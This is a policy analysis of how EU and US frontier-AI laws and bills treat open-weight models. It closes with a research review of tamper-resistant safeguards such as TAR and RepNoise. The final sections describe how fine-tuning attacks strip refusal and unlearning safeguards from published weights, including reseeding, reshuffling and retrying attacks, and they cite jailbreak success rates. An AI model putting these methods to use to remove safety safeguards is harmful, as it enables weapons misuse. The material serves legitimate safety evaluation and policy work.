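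Either way, the developer's report to the AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. A large difference may simply mean that a closed model's safeguards work well, but for an open-weight model it shows how much risk is held back by safeguards that someone who downloads the model may be able to remove.

Independent outside experts normally have to test the model as well. If the signatory looks for qualified evaluators early enough and finds none, it can proceed without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

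Monitoring continues after release. A developer that has published its model's weights can still use some of the methods the Code suggests, such as watching software repositories, public forums and social media, and collecting reports of misuse. It could learn a good deal this way about altered copies of its model. If what it learns undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must update its report to the AI Office, although by then it can do little about the copies.

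It is less certain whether a copy altered by a third party counts as the developer's "model". The Code's definition covers different versions of a model, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards and versions that people use widely, but it does not specify who must have made them. The obvious example is a company's internal version without refusal training, but a popular altered copy also fits the wording. The answer hardly matters before release, because the developer must already allow for safeguards failing. It could matter later for incident reports, which are due within ten days after a developer learns that its model was involved, "directly or indirectly", in a death. The word "indirectly" supports including altered copies.

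### Models that anyone can already download

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft and unauthorised release. They must identify likely attackers in advance, including outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty ends when the weights become available for download. Until then, an open-weight developer must protect them like any other signatory, which matters if it later decides that the model is too dangerous to publish.

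A model is exempt from Commitment 6 altogether if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are already public. The exemption is based on marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, as Epoch AI estimates, the exemption could remove a closed model's protection under Commitment 6 within a year of launch. One release by a company that never signed the Code could exempt many signatories' models, even if the released model had not passed any risk assessment. The text also refers only to capabilities in general, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a closed model that is weaker overall than an open one but stronger in biology. It would be sensible to compare the capabilities that matter for each risk, since Commitment 6 exists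 to keep those risks acceptable.

Commitments 4 and 5 contain no such exemption. A developer about to publish weights cannot use the existence of a stronger open model as a reason to skip the release test or the safeguards, but it can cite that model when it estimates the risk. The Code describes weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and it suggests looking at what other models on the market can do. If equally capable weights are already public, another set may lower those barriers very little. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss. But each new developer can repeat it, and a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the one before, could add up to a large increase in risk without any single release appearing significant.

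Under Appendix 2, a developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment under it. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, and a rival's downloaded weights are not sufficient unless the developer has everything else that a full assessment would require.

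The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between them that could materially increase the risk. Publishing weights can easily be such a difference. A company whose closed model depends on server-side filters for safety could not reasonably use it as the reference for an open-weight model, even if their scores were identical. An earlier open-weight release might be suitable. If the reference model later proves unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, but other people will already have the new model's weights.

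### Which developers have signed

The Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 included several companies that publish some of their models' weights, such as Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also reported this. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either. Some of the most widely used open-weight models therefore come from companies that have not promised to follow Measure 5.1. Article 55 still applies to these companies if they supply a model with systemic risk in the EU.

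The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. A company that signs the Code but publishes only smaller models therefore commits to relatively little. An open-weight developer's signature is no evidence that it has ever had to defend published weights under Measure 5.1.

The public may see little of how signatories apply the measure. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. Casper and colleagues found no published test of malicious fine-tuning other than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. However, they examined technical reports, not submissions under the Code, so other signatories may have described such tests privately to the AI Office.

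### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Inadequate safety precautions can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By comparison, SB 1047 would have penalised breaches of its safety duties only where there was actual harm or an imminent threat.

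The Commission can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For open-weight models, evaluation before release is much more useful, because a later restriction could at most stop websites from offering the weights in Europe. However, the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

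The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes one group of questions on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another on copyright and training data.

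Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms that she did not name. Chinese companies produce many of the leading open-weight models, so the Commission may already be asking about published weights, but it has not confirmed this.

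So far the Commission has focused mostly on cyberattacks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent incidents involving their models, including how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response. Virkkunen has described biological weapons as a future risk. She has also said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. This fits the release test in Commitment 4, although she was not discussing open weights.

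Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify them. Claims about safeguards against fine-tuning would be easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones, because once the weights are public, the AI Office can download and test them without the developer's cooperation. However, a bad result would come too late to prevent the release.

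None of these accounts of the Commission's enforcement, the latest dated 2 December 2026, reports a decision on any general-purpose model, open-weight or not. The Commission has therefore not yet shown publicly how robust a safeguard must be to count as "sufficiently robust" when anyone can fine-tune the weights.

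## State laws and federal bills in the United States since 2025

New York came closest to enacting the kind of safeguard duty that California's governor had vetoed. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required developers to implement appropriate safeguards and banned them from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Lawmakers had removed both provisions by spring 2026. New York, California and Illinois now have very similar laws on frontier AI, which mainly require developers to publish a safety framework. Proposals in Congress would go further and let the federal government stop a model's release.

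### The duty that New York passed

The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model by the same thresholds as SB 1047. It also counted models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs, if the computing power for distillation cost more than $5 million. Developers often publish the weights of distilled models, so this clause could have covered open releases far below the main thresholds.

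SB 1047 relied on a long definition of derivative models to settle who was responsible for an altered copy. The New York text had no such definition and instead covered altered copies through its definition of critical harm, which included harm that a developer's "release" of a model had materially enabled. If someone else fine-tuned the model and caused harm with it, a court would have applied the text's test for harm by an intervening person. The amount that person spent on fine-tuning would not have settled whether the developer was responsible, although the developer could have argued that the person was to blame.

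The developer had to describe in detail in its safety protocol how it tested whether people could increase the risk by misusing or modifying the model, combining it with other software, or using it to create another frontier model. Testing only the version that refuses harmful requests would not have fully met this requirement. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests.

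The security duty was narrower. It covered "frontier models within the large developer's control", so it did not apply to copies that others had downloaded. But reportable incidents included the critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model", if the failure was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Once weights are public, the only such controls are the licence and any tamper resistance the developer has trained into the model. If someone got around these controls and posted a copy that gave real help with weapons, the developer would probably have had to report it within 72 hours of finding out.

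The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court for an injunction. Neither remedy required anyone to have been harmed, so the New York text was stricter on this point than the final version of SB 1047.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary, described the release test as an "absolute prohibition". The wording supports this description, because no amount of care made deployment lawful once the risk was unreasonable. But the text did not define when a risk was unreasonable. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide. This somewhat overstates the power, as the attorney general would have had to persuade a court, but a developer deciding whether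 to publish would still have had little guidance. For a model that became seriously dangerous after cheap fine-tuning, the text would have effectively banned open release, for much the same reasons as SB 1047.

### What takes effect in New York in 2027

The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so it may have been in force for about a week before she signed the amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with language similar to California's law.

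The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one from 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and reviews whether they are adequate when deciding whether to deploy. The new article does not require the mitigations to be adequate, nor does it forbid deployment when they aren't.

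The legislative findings come closest to the old duty. They state that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and *California SB 53* (2025) has almost the same sentence. The New York article's duties add to those under other laws, so negligence suits remain possible. A victim's lawyer might quote this language in such a suit, but the state cannot penalise a developer for falling short of a finding.

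The words "comply with" make a developer's own promises legally binding. If a developer's framework promises not to publish weights unless the model stays below a danger threshold even after hostile fine-tuning, the developer breaks the law by publishing a model that fails this test. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A rival whose framework promises only refusal training and a licence could lawfully publish the same model, so each developer has a reason to promise little.

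A separate honesty rule limits this. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or its management of that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knows users can remove its model's refusals in an afternoon could not safely claim that they prevent weapons misuse of downloaded copies. This may be the most demanding part of the new article for a publisher of weights, which must either test what happens after fine-tuning or be careful about what it claims.

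The new article mostly does not regulate altered copies of models. The framework must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and on the natural reading, anyone else becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 computing operations of their own. Someone who removes a downloaded model's refusals with a few hours of training therefore has no duties under the article, and the original developer has no duty to pursue the copy.

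Lawmakers also changed the test for a large developer from money spent on computing power to annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A start-up that trains a frontier-scale model and gives away the weights may fall below that threshold. It must still publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the clause on violations penalizes only large frontier developers. The clause also omits injunctions, so the attorney general no longer has explicit power to ask a court to stop a release.

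Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* concludes from the amended act that regulators care less about dictating how developers achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks. That is fair, but a developer can show it has considered a risk without having reduced it.

### The same template in California and Illinois

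California's SB 53 became the template for later legislation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework it requires must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and its strategies for mitigating that risk. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the framework must cover how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to deploy. The legislative committee noted that the law sets no standards for any of these.

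SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". This is directly relevant to open-weight models, which are usually some months behind the frontier. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could be trained with too little computing power to fall under these laws.

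Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law otherwise closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws.

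The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The auditor could find that a company skipped a fine-tuning test it had promised, but would have no mandate to decide that the company should have promised a better test.

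The four state texts compare as follows:

| Text | What it requires on safeguards | What the developer must secure |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "Implement appropriate safeguards", and no deployment at unreasonable risk | "frontier models within the large developer's control" |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework describing mitigations, which the developer must follow | "unreleased model weights" |
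| SB 53 (California) | A published framework describing mitigations | "unreleased model weights" |
| SB 315 (Illinois), engrossed version | A published framework describing mitigations, which the developer must follow, with annual audits | "unreleased model weights" |

The clause about protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer covers an open-weight model only until the day of release. A company that offers a model through an API has released the model in an everyday sense, but the clause refers to weights, which the company has not released, so it almost certainly still has to protect them.

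None of these laws therefore requires a developer to stop strangers from modifying the weights it publishes. Critics objected that early versions of SB 1047 did require this, but that objection does not apply to the enacted state laws. A critic can still object to the cost of the paperwork, or to the chance that future legislators will build on these laws. A more serious objection, for someone worried about biological weapons, is that a developer can comply with all three laws and still publish a dangerous model, provided that its framework allows publication and it describes the risk honestly.

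### How the FRONTIER Act treats published weights

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create a federal version of this template and add outside assessments and emergency powers. It defines three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over the previous three years. A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

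Under the spending test, a laboratory that trains a powerful open-weight model cheaply could stay out of the large tier and so avoid the framework and audit duties, whatever the model can do. A new under secretary of commerce would be in charge and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model released with open weights from the first day would need a report because it is new. The U.S. House text lists "releasing a model weight" as a substantial modification, so a company that sells access to a model and later publishes its weights would have to report again. The under secretary would write criteria for deciding which changes count as substantial.

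This clause is useful but has two weaknesses. First, the report may come out at the same time as the weights, too late for anyone to act on it. Second, the report must include the risk assessments a developer made under its framework, but only large developers need to have a framework, so a smaller developer could publish a frontier-scale model with a report that doesn't cover catastrophic risk.

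A large developer must describe how it protects "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. "Nonpublic" is clearer than the states' term, "unreleased", but under both terms the duty ends once the weights are published.

The federal bill's definition of a critical safety incident is less careful, because it includes unauthorised "modification of" a frontier model's weights with no exception for weights that are already public. The New York and Illinois texts have a similar clause but count a modification only if it leads to death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill omits. The federal bill requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

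Whether a third party's fine-tuning is "unauthorised" would presumably depend on the licence. If a permissive licence lets people change the model freely, fine-tuning it to remove refusals is authorised, and the developer has nothing to report until harm follows. A developer whose licence forbids such changes might have to report every altered copy it learns about. The more cautious developer would then have the heavier reporting burden, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted. Restoring the condition about injury, or adding the word "nonpublic", would solve this.

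### Weighing a model's benefits against catastrophe

The bill would require very large developers to undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the under secretary licenses. The organisation would apply the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

This standard is more favorable to open weights than Commitment 4 of the EU Code, whose main test is whether the risk is acceptable, regardless of benefits. It may be too lenient, because it compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, rather than the benefit and risk added by publishing the weights.

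As a hypothetical example, suppose a model behind an API would bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Publishing the weights would raise the benefits to $52 billion but also raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100, for an expected loss of $10 billion. The open release passes the test because its benefits exceed its expected loss. Yet the net benefit falls from $49 billion to $42 billion, so the public would be better off if the company kept the weights private. The release would fail a test that compared marginal risk with marginal benefit, but the bill's definition does not call for one.

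Real figures would be far less certain, because nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a particular model helps someone cause a pandemic, and estimates of the benefits of open models are not much better. So two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same release.

Section 5 would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an assessor, obstructing its work, or failing to report properly, but not for falling short of the standard itself. A developer that receives a critical report has 14 days to describe the corrective actions it has taken or intends to take. The assessor then gives its opinion of those actions, and both documents are used in a report to the under secretary. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the assessment, so the pressure to meet the standard comes largely from public exposure.

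The bill also does not require an assessor's approval before a release. Assessors report at least every six months, and a company could publish weights between two reports. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, which would include publishing weights. However, any correction recommended then would affect only future copies and future models.

The licensing rules may still give assessors a reason to be strict about open weights. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective action, and that the developer was at fault for not taking it. Once weights are public, there may be no adequate correction to recommend, so a sensible assessor would raise its doubts before publication. The licence is the main thing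 assessors stand to lose, because the bill makes them almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

Few publishers of open weights would face this process. The very large tier describes companies such as Google and Meta. No outside party would assess whether mitigation is good enough at smaller laboratories, or at foreign ones that spend less.

### When dangerous help is already public

The federal bill's exclusion for public information does not cover answers that are available only from other foundation models. However, its weapons clause applies to "assistance that is not publicly available", which leaves it partly unclear whether such answers count as public under that clause. The state laws instead refer to "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to that list.

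Courts would probably conclude that answers from another foundation model do not count as publicly available. The wording does allow a developer to argue that once a rival has published a model that gives a certain kind of help, that help is publicly available, so its own model creates no catastrophic risk by giving it too. But under that reading the exclusion would have almost no effect, because the weapons clause would already leave out any information the public could find from any source, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. A short amendment would be a safer way to settle the question.

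The exclusion's drafters chose not to count rivals' models as public sources, because otherwise a single careless laboratory anywhere in the world could set the standard for everyone. In doing so, they accepted that an American developer might have to treat a model as a catastrophic risk even when withholding it would protect nobody, since equally capable weights are free to download.

### Emergency orders and copies that nobody can recall

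Section 8 contains the bill's strongest power, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would ordinarily last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

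Such an order may restrict "particular means or channels of access" and may depend on whether specified safeguards are present. Before a model's weights are published, the secretary could therefore forbid a company to release them but let it keep serving the model through a filtered API. No enacted state law gives officials a comparable power.

Read literally, the definitions would let officials use the power before an attack is close, despite the word "imminent". An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of the specified harms. A secretary could therefore find that weights about to go online create a present risk even if any attack is years away. A court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a deferential standard. Except for constitutional claims,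 no court could review a provisional order until a final one had followed.

The power weakens sharply after publication. An order formally covers any model made by fine-tuning the original, compressing it or merging it with another, as well as later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A stranger who has already downloaded the weights and fine-tunes them at home is not acting in concert with anyone. A website that knowingly kept hosting the developer's official copy might be, but one that hosts an unrelated person's altered copy probably is not.

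Under section 8, the secretary could stop the developer from distributing more copies and from releasing an improved version. The section does not require anyone to retrieve or destroy existing copies, and such a requirement would achieve little. For open weights, the power is therefore useful only if the secretary learns of a danger before release. The best source would be an assessor, which must refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have assessors. For other developers, the first official notice might be the transparency report published with the weights.

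The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That could complicate attempts to use other powers, such as export controls, for the same purpose.

### What states could still require

The bill would stop states from enforcing new obligations on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this clause targets.

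The three areas (disclosure, audits and incident reporting) match what the state laws now contain. They do not obviously include the duty to implement appropriate safeguards or the ban on deploying a model at unreasonable risk, both of which New York removed. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, California might lose most of SB 53 but still be free to enact something like SB 1047.

Other wording in the bill, however, suggests that the drafters did not want states to regulate releases. One clause preserves state laws on the use and deployment of AI only where they impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". But this clause limits an exception and does not itself prohibit anything, so a state would have a respectable argument that it could impose its own safeguard duty. Publishers of open weights who welcome the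 bill as protection from such duties should not rely on it without clearer language.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that returns to the older idea. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report about talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to two Senate aides, the bill would impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

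By 14 September 2026 the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Cruz wrote that the talks concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The word "goal" matters a great deal for an open-weight developer. A duty to design with the goal of preventing catastrophe is about effort and intention, so a developer could meet it by filtering training data, training for tamper resistance and testing the result honestly, even if a determined attacker later defeated these safeguards. The reported wording therefore describes a duty of care rather than a guarantee, but small changes to it could alter that, as they did with SB 1047.

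The power to block a release is simpler, since it would apply before the weights are published, when intervention can still help, and would not depend on how a court later defines reasonable conduct. It would also give officials direct control over whether a company may publish its model, so it matters to publishers of open weights who runs the tests and whether those tests include fine-tuning. A model that seems harmless because it refuses dangerous requests could pass a test of the unmodified version but fail one that includes modified versions.

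The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If legislators define "most advanced" by comparison with the best current models, most open-weight releases would be exempt, because they trail those models by some months. A fixed threshold of dangerous capability would cover any open-weight model that reached it. The fixed threshold makes more sense for preventing weapons misuse, because a weapons-capable model is no less dangerous after a better model appears.

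### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the government encourage the publication of weights, which the texts above restrict, describe or leave alone. Leading American laboratories are asking Congress for antitrust protection so they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese efforts to copy their models through distillation. The institute proposes granting this protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

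The institute first points out that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models. Users have posted more than 151,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models there, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. The institute believes that American models are released too irregularly for developers to plan around, and that developers would choose more of them if releases were regular.

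It also argues that Chinese models are less safe, citing a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the U.S. government's centre for AI standards. When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. That large difference matters to a business that wants a safe product, but it matters much less for weapons misuse of open weights, since a person who can fine-tune a model does not need a jailbreak. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one that refuses more often would therefore make ordinary use safer but might not reduce the worst-case risk.

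The Chinese lead also complicates the case for strict American duties, because releasing a slightly weaker American model may add less risk when a Chinese model is already available. This is true only if the Chinese model is equally good at the dangerous task, and download figures do not show whether it is.

Because the proposal is voluntary, it does not impose a duty that laboratories may be unable to meet. A laboratory that cannot make a model safe enough to publish can legally keep it private, although it would presumably have to offer a different model to keep its antitrust protection. A company with valuable protection to lose will want each scheduled release to pass its evaluation, so the evaluators would need to be independent enough to delay a release. They would also need to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, because otherwise passing would be little evidence that modified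 copies are safe.

The institute concedes that its models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without threatening the intellectual property of existing firms. These conditions are in tension, but it argues that a zone exists where a model can meet all three, "even if it is narrow". How narrow it is depends partly on whether developers can make a capable model that stays safe after other people modify it.

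## Training models to resist modification: TAR and later tests

A developer could publish weights at much lower legal risk if strangers could not remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Until 2024 no method had come close to preventing this for large language models, and some researchers considered the problem intractable. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made the first prominent claim of success in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They said their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), produced safeguards that could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Ordinary refusal training fails after a handful of steps.

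Tamirisa and colleagues argued that if malicious people can easily customise a model, its developer may already be unintentionally breaching the duty of reasonable care under American tort law.

### How TAR works

TAR first adds a conventional safeguard to a finished model. In the main experiments, this stage trained the model so that text on a dangerous subject made its internal activity close to random noise, while training on harmless text preserved its other abilities. Fine-tuning can still reverse this safeguard.

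The second stage repeats a cycle of simulated attack and repair. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures the attack's success at several points. In the outer loop, it restores the weights from before the attack and adjusts them slightly in a direction that would have made the attack less successful. The researchers ran this cycle 750 times with several kinds of simulated attack. They adapted the idea from meta-learning, which is normally used to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, and used it to find starting weights from which the model will learn one subject badly.

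This procedure alone could wreck the model, since a model that knows nothing resists every attack. TAR therefore includes a further term that penalises damage to ordinary ability. With θ standing for the weights, it searches for the θ that minimises:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is a score that is low when the attack has failed. L_retain is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text has barely changed since the first stage. The fixed numbers λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between these aims, and for biology the researchers set them to 4 and 1.

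Finding the best adjustment exactly would require tracing the effect of every starting weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. The researchers approximated it by working out which change would have helped at a given point in the attack and applying that change to the starting weights.

The TAR team also had to decide how to score a failed attack. Earlier work on smaller models had rewarded large errors on the forbidden subject. When the team tried this, the errors rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell, so an attacker who kept going would still have succeeded. The team got better results by rewarding entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. By the end of training with that score, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

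### Results on dangerous knowledge and ordinary ability

The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and made separate versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. They measured general ability with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, leaving out those closest to the subject being restricted. A model that guesses scores 25 per cent on either test.

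Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the paper under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference. For that version they ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the others, by default for 500 steps. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Field | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | Best of four other methods, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General ability, without and with TAR |
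|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

After the attacks, TAR's chemistry and cybersecurity models still scored close to random guessing, and its biology model scored not far above it. Models protected by the other methods regained most of the knowledge. But TAR lowered general ability scores by an average of 10.6 points, and the biology model lost about 30 per cent of its margin over guessing on that measure.

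The averages also hide some clear failures of the defence. Twenty of the 26 attacks left the biology model at 44 per cent or below, usually near 25. The other six brought it back to between 52 and 68 per cent, and the most effective nearly restored it to the undefended model's score. No attack on the chemistry or cybersecurity model was as effective.

The researchers acknowledged that TAR's resistance was uneven against one cheap, common kind of fine-tuning and against some attack settings unlike those used in training. They could repair a weakness once they knew about it. When they added a previously successful type of attack to those simulated in training, the biology model's score after that attack fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. This is encouraging for a developer that can foresee the attacks it will face, but anyone holding the weights can try one that nobody simulated.

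TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, the safeguard developers mostly rely on. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR version succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. The TAR version also scored lower on a test of conversation, with 6.3 out of 10 against the ordinary model's 8.1.

People who download open-weight models often want to adapt them for harmless work, and TAR partly allows this. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score for dangerous knowledge rose by only two points. Biologists could have more trouble, because when TAR blocks an attack, the model's general ability also falls. A laboratory whose data overlaps with the forbidden subject might therefore ruin its own copy.

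### Why thousands of steps became hundreds

The 2024 version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the 2025 version claimed only hundreds. Between the two versions, another team, from Princeton and Google, retested TAR and found that its results depended heavily on small details. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in December 2024, examined TAR's version for dangerous biology and RepNoise, an older defence for refusals.

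The researchers deliberately limited their tests to the models that each defence's developers had released and to fine-tuning attacks, the only kind the original papers had used. They then varied test details that might seem unimportant.

One such detail was the random seed, a number that determines the order in which fine-tuning examples are usually shuffled. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different seeds. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60 per cent for all three attacks. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate, but the TAR team had been lucky with its seeds. An attacker can repeat an attack until it works, and five attempts were enough here.

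RepNoise had a similar weakness. Its developers had turned shuffling off. When Qi and colleagues turned it on, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three attack strengths they tried. Three quarters of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original teams' training programs with a widely used standard one. One attack had sometimes failed, but after a small change to its settings that the TAR team had not tried, it consistently recovered most of the score.

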